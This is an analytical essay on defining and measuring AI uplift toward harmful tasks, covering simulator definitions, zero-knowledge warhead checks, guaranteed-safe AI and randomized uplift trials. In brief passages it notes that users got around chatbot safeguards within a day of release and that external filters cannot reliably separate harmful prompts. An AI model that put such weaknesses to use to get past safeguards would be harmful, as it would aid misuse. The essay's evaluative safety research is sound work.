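An assistant often receives confidential information along with its instructions, such as its owner's medical history. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, define the leakage of such information through a game:

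1. A challenger draws a model and, independently, a confidential text, each from a specified distribution.
2. The adversary sends the model *k* prompts, one at a time, and reads each response.
3. The adversary guesses whether the text has a certain property, such as mentioning diabetes, and wins if the guess is right.

We can add a simulator to the game by copying the encryption proof, in which the adversary received an encryption of zeros. The simulator makes up a confidential text, gives it to a copy of the model, and lets the adversary question that copy. The adversary's guess then can't depend on the real text. If 10 per cent of owners have diabetes, the simulator can be right at most 90 per cent of the time, the same as always guessing "no". An adversary who is right 97 per cent of the time with the real assistant has gained at least 7 percentage points from leakage.

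This simulator is easy to write because the secret is a definite string. The challenger draws the secret after the simulator is fixed, so it can't be hard-wired into the simulator. The simulator can also use the model, because the secret is in the prompt. With uplift, the model itself may be the source of the help, so the simulator has to work without the model.

Writing the simulator doesn't prove that a particular assistant won't leak confidential text. A company can guarantee that it won't by removing the text from the prompt whenever a stranger is asking. The stranger then talks to a model that never received the text, and the simulator can run the same model.

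### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Researchers have also built a simulator for a secret about a physical object. A disarmament treaty might require a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors would want to check that each one is genuine. But the measurements that would convince them could also reveal how the warhead is built. Earlier proposals relied on *information barriers*, electronic systems that analyse the measurements and show the inspector only a green or red light. The host country could tamper with such a system, and the inspector could use it to spy.

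Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed an alternative in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), in which nobody measures the sensitive information. Their paper from two years earlier, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, illustrates the idea with bags of marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that each pair is equal. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both. If the totals are equal, he is convinced that the bags match but learns almost nothing about how many marbles were in them. If Alice had made one pair unequal, Bob would have caught her nine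 times out of ten.

For warheads, the buckets are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a tube adds up the neutrons from several exposures without electronics. If a warhead stands between a neutron source and a row of tubes, its thick parts block more neutrons, and the bubble counts form a picture of its interior.

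Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), describe how to prevent this picture from ever appearing. The inspector first picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site, where the weapons are likely to be real. The inspection then proceeds as follows:

1. Both sides agree on a target count, which is the number of bubbles that a tube would show if nothing stood in the beam. Suppose it is 1,000.
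2. The host works out in private how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position, and preloads each tube with the rest. If a thick part would produce 400 bubbles and a thin part 700, the host preloads those tubes with 600 and 300.
3. The inspector, who can't see the preloads, decides which set of tubes to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the inspected item.
4. Both sides watch the exposures and then count the bubbles.

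If both objects are genuine, every tube ends up with about 1,000 bubbles. The counts vary because neutrons strike at random, and this variation must not reveal anything either. The typical variation in such counts is the square root of the average. If the host preloaded exactly 600 and 300 bubbles, the totals would vary by about 20 behind the thick part and 26 behind the thin part, and after many measurements an inspector could use the difference to map the warhead. The host therefore creates the preloads with neutrons too, so that they vary in the same way. Every total then varies by about 32, wherever the tube was.

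The simulator just has to draw random numbers with an average of 1,000 and the right variation. It needs only the target count, which the inspector helped to set. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) write in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that the inspector "could have sampled this a priori" and so learns nothing.

The measurement is still worth making because a fake would give a different result. The host could try to hide a fake by preloading tubes to match it, but the inspector chooses where each set goes. Suppose one of ten objects is the reference warhead and the other nine are identical fakes. The host prepares nine sets of tubes for the fakes and one for the real warhead. The inspector assigns the right set to the reference warhead only one time in ten. If a mismatched object passes 10 per cent of the time, the host escapes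 detection with probability at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second, independent test reduces this to less than 4 per cent.

Philippe and colleagues tried the method with seven tubes, using a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. They repeated each measurement ten times, for a combined target of 1,191 bubbles per tube, and calculated how often chance alone would make a genuine item deviate from the target by at least as much:

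| Inspected item | Probability of a deviation this large by chance |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | At most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The measurement of the matching item looked like random noise, and three of the four fakes were unmistakable. Detecting the fourth reliably would take a stricter threshold or more measurements. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed the safe use of the technique on actual warheads among the open questions.

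The host's secret is safe only if the host is honest and the equipment is accurate. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues for Sandia National Laboratories, points out that a slightly misaligned warhead would leave visible edges in the counts. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the tubes would show only the preloads, which reveal the whole design. The review also notes that the test proves only that the objects match, so without a trustworthy reference warhead, they could all be empty containers.

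The simulator is so short because the designers fixed the honest result in advance. The inspector learns only that the objects match. Some AI services could work similarly. An AI that checks a laboratory's inventory might print "nothing missing" almost every day, and a simulator could print the same words. But people usually ask a chatbot a question because they can't predict the answer, so any preload that cancelled out the answer would make the chatbot useless.

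### What a proof about a chatbot would need

Suppose a company wants to prove that its general-purpose chatbot gives no uplift for opening a certain safe. The chatbot refuses to explain how to work out the combination from the wear on the safe's parts, but it helps with photography, metalwork and old manuals.

The proof would have to cover every possible conversation. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces. A million random tests without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about three in a million, but only for prompts like those tested, and an attacker will look for other kinds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Filters around the model can't provide the guarantee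 in general either. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

The company would also need a formal test of harm. It's easy to see whether a safe is open, but a proof about a chatbot starts from the text it produces, so the proof would need a mathematical account of how that text leads someone to open the safe. A simpler test, such as a list of forbidden phrases, might work in ordinary conversations but fail once an attacker looks for ways around it.

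Finally, the company would have to assume that people who don't know how to read the wear can't work it out for themselves, even if the chatbot helps with everything else. If they can, the chatbot's harmless answers on metalwork may be enough to give them the method. This assumption has the same role as the assumption in cryptography that nobody can feasibly factor large numbers, but it is much harder to check.

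### Assumptions that a challenge could refute

Cryptographers can't prove that factoring is hard, so they want to find out as soon as possible if it isn't. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor proposed judging an assumption by how easily a public challenge could refute it. For factoring, somebody publishes the product of two large primes and challenges others to find them. Anyone can check a solution by multiplying the primes.

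A single number is not quite enough as a challenge. Suppose the assumption is that no fast program can factor more than one in a million of these products. A program that could factor two in a million would refute it, but would almost certainly fail on a single number picked at random. Naor's solution is to publish a short mathematical condition that many products satisfy, and to accept the factors of any of them. The challenge is still short and easy to check, and a program that rarely succeeds can still solve it.

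Other assumptions are harder to test. To test the claim that a pseudorandom generator is sound, one can publish many pairs of strings, each with one random string and one from the generator, and challenge people to tell which is which, but the publisher has to keep the answers secret. For some assumptions, the only known test is to run the challenger's program. Naor also gives an example that fits none of his categories, the assumption that for every program that produces certain pairs of numbers, another produces the same pairs along with the secret exponent behind them. To refute this, a critic would have to show that the second program doesn't exist, and nobody knows how to turn that into a challenge.

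The claim that a chatbot gives no uplift has the same form, because it states that for every adversary there is a simulator. To refute it, a critic would have to show that nothing people could try without the chatbot would work as well. Semantic security has this form too, but cryptographers derive it from assumptions that someone could refute by solving a challenge. In Naor's view, deriving security from such assumptions is what makes a proof interesting.

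The company could try to do the same by offering a prize to anyone who opens the safe without AI. If somebody wins, its assumption about what people can't do unaided is in trouble. But the challenge would be much weaker than one for factoring:

- **Effort:** If one team in 10,000 could succeed, about 30,000 teams would have to try for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The company can't let one team stand for all of them, as a program can be run on many numbers.
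- **Fresh instances:** Anyone can generate new numbers to factor. A manufacturer can design new safes, but nobody can design a new set of facts about a dangerous microbe. Once somebody publishes the answer, the challenge is over.
- **Supervision:** A factoring challenge allows any method. The safe challenge has to exclude AI, which is hard to enforce when people work at home for months.
- **Danger:** The factors of a challenge number are harmless, but a winning entry in a weapons challenge would be a method for making a weapon.

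A company could hold the contest with a harmless task instead, but we could draw conclusions about weapons from a failure to solve it only if the two tasks were equally hard in the relevant ways. For dangerous knowledge, the assumption is therefore much harder to refute, if it is false, than the assumption that factoring is hard. A proof that rests on it would replace uncertainty about the chatbot with uncertainty about its users.

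### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to replace much of today's testing with proofs. A *guaranteed safe* AI system would have three components besides the AI itself. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, the *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally this evidence is a proof that others can check, but it may also be a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

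Their scale for verifiers runs from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a form of automated red-teaming is level 4. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where developers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they haven't yet covered.

For uplift, the specification could be the inequality in the candidate definition, which compares what happens with the AI to what would have happened without it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow such counterfactual specifications. But the world model would then have to predict what people could achieve with the baseline resources, so it would have to contain the simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification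 could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read an AI's beliefs.

Since people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a range of possible behaviours and require the specification to hold for all of them. This works for a self-driving car that must stop whether a pedestrian steps forward or back. For uplift, we would again have to decide which users' backgrounds to include. A useful chatbot may fail the specification if the range includes people who lack only one step of a harmful project, but the proof doesn't cover those people if they are left out.

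They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, partly by arguing that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most 0.1 per cent at each step, a proof that covers 500 steps holds in reality with probability at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. But a 39 per cent allowance for error is useless when the permitted success gap is one in 10,000.

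Another answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be right for an AI that acts on its own, but it is less convincing for misuse, because a person can follow a chatbot's instructions and succeed by trial and error, even if nobody could have predicted which people would succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

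Recent work has made progress mostly on parts of the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn a simplified model of an environment and measure how far it departs from the original. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors elsewhere, such as in memory or planning, can still lead to unsafe decisions. This research mainly concerns AI agents that act in an environment, whereas a proof about uplift would need a model of what people do with advice.

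Proofs are more practical when the specification concerns only a machine's inputs and outputs. One way to write such a specification is to choose a condition that is stricter than necessary but easy to check. For the service that searches a public collection, the condition could be that every answer consists of the ten passages the public search program selects. A verifier can check this without a model of the user, but the check doesn't measure how much time the service saves.

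Dalrymple and colleagues give another example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The machine receives a sequence and either makes it or rejects it, so the specification can be a rule about sequences. The guarantee covers only the sequences that the rule excludes and only the machines that have it. But if a harmful project depends on one of these machines, the safeguard stops the adversary and the simulator at the same step, whatever advice a chatbot has given.

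## How much do uplift trials tell us about the definition?

Nobody can yet prove that a general chatbot gives no uplift, so researchers try to measure it by experiment. They give an AI to one group but not to another, then compare how many people in each group complete a task. The largest such trial in a working laboratory found no significant difference between the groups. That result is consistent with the candidate definition, but also with an AI that gives attackers a good deal of help.

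### A trial in a working laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers told them each task's goal but not how to reach it.

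The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. People in the control arm could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but not post in them, and firewalls blocked messaging apps, email and all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI arm had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which arm a sample came from.

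The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the control arm.

Other results favoured the AI arm. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the control arm, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

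The parts of the trial correspond to the parts of the candidate definition as follows:

| Definition | Trial |
|---|---|
| AI service *M* | Models from three companies, without safety classifiers |
| Adversary *A* | 77 novices with the AI |
| Simulator *S* | 76 novices without it |
| Baseline resources *B* | The web without AI, and an equipped laboratory |
| Background information *z* | Little laboratory experience, and four hours of training in using AI |
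| Harmful task *t* | Harmless tasks that resemble making a virus |
| Resource overhead *c* | 1, because both arms had the same time |

The trial is stricter than the definition in two of these rows. The public can't normally use the models without their filters, so the trial tested a more helpful *M* than most attackers would have. And if the definition allows *c* = 2, the control arm should have had 16 weeks, so a trial with equal time can find a gap that the definition allows.

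Researchers can also measure *c* directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If the baseline includes Opus 4.6, a stand-in would need a *c* of about 1.8 to match that level. The task was harmless, and because everyone had a strong AI, the pilot doesn't show how long people would have taken without one.

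### Two underestimates

The definition must hold for every adversary, including one who makes the best possible use of the AI, and it lets the simulator make the best possible use of the baseline. A trial measures only what its recruits did, which may not be the best use of either.

When somebody in the control arm succeeds, a route without AI exists, at least for a person like them. A failure doesn't show that there was no route, because the person may have trusted a poor source or stopped coming. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Apart from chance, the control arm's success rate is therefore a minimum for what a simulator could achieve, and the AI arm's success rate is a minimum for what an adversary could achieve.

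Subtracting one lower bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gap. Suppose that people could succeed at best 20 per cent of the time with the AI and 8 per cent with the web, a gap of 12 points. Recruits who use both badly might succeed 5 per cent and 6 per cent of the time, and the AI would appear to lower their success rate slightly. If they used the AI well and the web badly, the trial would exaggerate the gap.

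There is good evidence that people in trials use AI badly. In Hong and colleagues' AI arm, 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often outscored novices with access to several models. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, leading experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice who copied a recent model's answers would have scored about twice as high as the novices in the study.

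For this reason Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone as well as people with and without it. If the AI alone does better than people who have it, those people's results understate what an adversary could do. This check works for questions on a screen but not for laboratory work, which a chatbot can't do unaided.

### The best that people can do without help

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, ran an experiment to find the best that people could do with baseline resources, rather than the average. The laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear weapon from published information. Officials called the next country to acquire the bomb the "Nth country" because they didn't know which it would be.

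The Nth Country Experiment aimed to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began in May 1964 and worked half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had unclassified computing and technical support, but they could question the laboratory's experts only in writing. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, this rule was meant to keep an expert's raised eyebrow from giving something away. The firewalls in Hong and colleagues' trial had a similar purpose.

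The laboratory had planned for the experiment to last one year, but it formally ended in April 1967, nearly three years after it began, and took three person-years of work. Government reviewers have blacked out the report's main conclusions, but according to other records the experiment was a success. According to a State Department notice, the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson later recalled hearing that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

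The physicists worked from open sources, so one success was enough to show that a simulator existed. If an AI had helped an equally able team reach a similar design, it would mostly have saved them time. A trial on a hundred ordinary science graduates might have produced no successes and so failed to show that a simulator existed.

The experiment doesn't show what less able people could do. When asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Even with a design, the greatest obstacle to building a weapon is still obtaining the nuclear material.

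Dobson and his colleagues also wrote that they kept underestimating how long the stand-ins would need. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the control arm to complete the core tasks, and experts and practised forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12 per cent, but only 6.6 per cent did. But the control arm was much better at growing cells than anyone had expected. Estimates of what people can do without an AI are therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

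An Nth Country Experiment for biological weapons would come closer to the definition than an ordinary trial, but any success would be dangerous in itself. In the original experiment, the physicists' design was secret under US law as soon as they produced it.

### Which gaps can a trial exclude?

Even for an average over recruits, the number of participants limits which values of ε a trial can test. In Hong and colleagues' trial the difference on the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is

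√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −9 to +6 points. A formula that copes better with small numbers of successes gives −10 to +7.

The trial therefore supports a claim of no average uplift only if ε is about 7 points or more. An average gain of 3 points, the value of ε in the safe example, remains quite possible. A gain of 6 points is also quite possible, and would mean 600 more successes among 10,000 attackers like these recruits.

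The trial looks more informative if we compare the two success rates as a ratio. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. But about 7 per cent of people can do this task without AI. If only one person in 1,000 could, a control arm of 76 and an AI arm of 77 would probably both contain no successes, even if AI made success five times as likely.

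To plan a trial, researchers choose the two success rates they want to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, this comes to about 4,700 people in each arm, a total 61 times the number Hong and colleagues recruited. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95 per cent chance of detection, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That takes about 7,700 people in each arm. The ε of 1 in 10,000 from the earlier table is out of reach, because telling 0.51 per cent from 0.5 per cent would take nearly eight million people in each arm.

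Intermediate steps provide more data because more people complete them. Hong and colleagues used them to find a pattern in favour of the AI that they could not see in the nine full successes. But someone who gets further before failing has still failed, and we don't know how often that progress would turn into success with more time.

An average can also hide large gains by a few people. Suppose that four of the 77 people in the AI arm each became 50 points more likely to succeed and nobody else gained anything. The average would rise by 2.6 points, well inside the interval. Since each person was in only one arm, nobody could tell which four had gained. Hong and colleagues found no effect of reasoning ability, biology experience or familiarity with AI on how much people benefited, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder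 tasks.

### The same models on a screen, and newer models

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it.

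The two trials measured different tasks. Answering questions about an experiment mostly takes knowledge, which a chatbot can supply as text, but growing cells also takes manual skill and a trained eye. Both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The candidate definition concerns completed harmful tasks, so the laboratory result is closer to it. Answering on-screen questions with four times the baseline accuracy is a warning sign, but that accuracy shouldn't be used in the inequality as a success rate for completed tasks.

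Wrong advice also held the AI arm back. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible answers that were wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports how much this mattered in one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a collection and join them. The choice can be made entirely on a computer.

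According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI arm had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that lack of manual skill had stopped the rest. But many had requested several pieces, some of them wrong. When Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the bench from 21 per cent to 41 per cent.

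The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. The real number would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better at lab work.

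There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with a formula fitted to earlier trials. But they list only nine public evaluations of uplift, which is very little data for such a formula, and these used different tasks and often didn't state the number of participants. Two of the nine came from Anthropic and asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The one published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a statistically significant uplift ratio of 2.1, but a later one found a ratio of 1.5 for the same model, which was not significant.

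### Two proposals for measuring uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to agree on a common method, and a second framework from 2026 has the same goal. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe how Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two frameworks differ in their *estimand*, the quantity that a study sets out to estimate, and in how they turn it into a decision:

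| | Vaccaro and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Performance with the AI divided by performance without it | Rise in experts' average ratings of attack plans |
| Baseline | Web search, documentation and other common tools | The internet through a traditional search engine |
| Decision rule | Regulators set a ratio that triggers review; a claim of safety needs an equivalence test | Material uplift if the rise is statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the scale |

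Gupta and colleagues had usable data from 527 participants with limited scientific training. One group wrote a plan using a search engine and revised it with the AI on a second day. Another group had only the search engine, and a third had the AI from the start. Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the AI. Comparing the groups gave two estimates of uplift, one for writing a plan from scratch and one for improving an existing plan. The rule counts uplift as material only if the same rating passes both the significance test and the 10 per cent test in both comparisons. The model's uplift was material in one of the four weapon categories, but no longer was after Amazon added safeguards.

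In the comparison for revised plans, people got both the AI and a second day to work. Nobody spent that day revising a plan with the search engine alone. In the terms of the candidate definition, the adversary got two days and the simulator one, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

For a rating such as the estimated probability of success, 10 per cent of the scale is 10 percentage points. A rise from 1 to 10 per cent would therefore not count as material, although it multiplies the estimate by 10, while a rise from 50 to 60 per cent would count, although it multiplies the estimate by 1.2. If the ratings are roughly right and there are many attackers, a threshold of 10 points is far too high.

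The frameworks also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Gupta and colleagues tighten the significance test to allow for the number of ratings they compare. With 20 comparisons, for example, they would test each at the 0.25 per cent level instead of 5 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that corrections this strict can make researchers miss real risks. They also object to treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety, since the study may have been too small. In an *equivalence test*, researchers state a bound beforehand and claim safety only if the data exclude a larger effect. Hong and colleagues' main outcome would pass such a test with a bound of 7 points but fail with a bound of 3.

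The equivalence test is the better rule for claims of no uplift, because it corresponds directly to the inequality, with the bound as ε. Under Gupta and colleagues' rule, a developer could make a finding of uplift less likely by recruiting fewer people.

Both frameworks have to use harmless substitutes for the real task. Gupta and colleagues' specialists judged plans that nobody carried out. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring how similar a safe task is to the dangerous one. They would also check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other, using pairs of tasks that researchers can study. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is a weak requirement because uplift on the safe task would then account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one.

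### From evidence to a threshold decision

Developers combine trials with expert ratings and benchmark scores to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and they report the decision in the model's system card. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's planning trials contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. The ratio in those trials was 2.5, half the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect.

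When the evidence is unclear, a developer's decision depends on whether it takes precautions unless it can rule out uplift, or only once uplift is shown. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Given Hong and colleagues' main outcome, a developer following the first rule would take precautions for any ε below about 7 points, although the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm. A developer that acted only on a significant increase would take no precautions.

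Anthropic's decisions in 2026 have not all followed one rule. With Mythos 5.1, the company erred on the side of caution about known weapons, but relied partly on expert ratings to clear the model for novel ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the companies' policies, describes an earlier decision on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic stated in its system card that the model did not pass the threshold for novel weapons, which then covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. But Anthropic also acknowledged that, read literally, this wording already applied to Opus 4.7 and many existing models.

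*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also points out that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which evaluation results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The company can therefore weigh new kinds of evidence, but outsiders can't check whether a given result should have led to a different decision.

A developer could make such decisions easier to check by publishing ε and the planned size of a trial before recruiting anyone. If about 6 per cent of people succeed with or without the AI, a trial must be ten times the size of Hong and colleagues', with about 775 people in each arm, to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an average gain of 3 percentage points.
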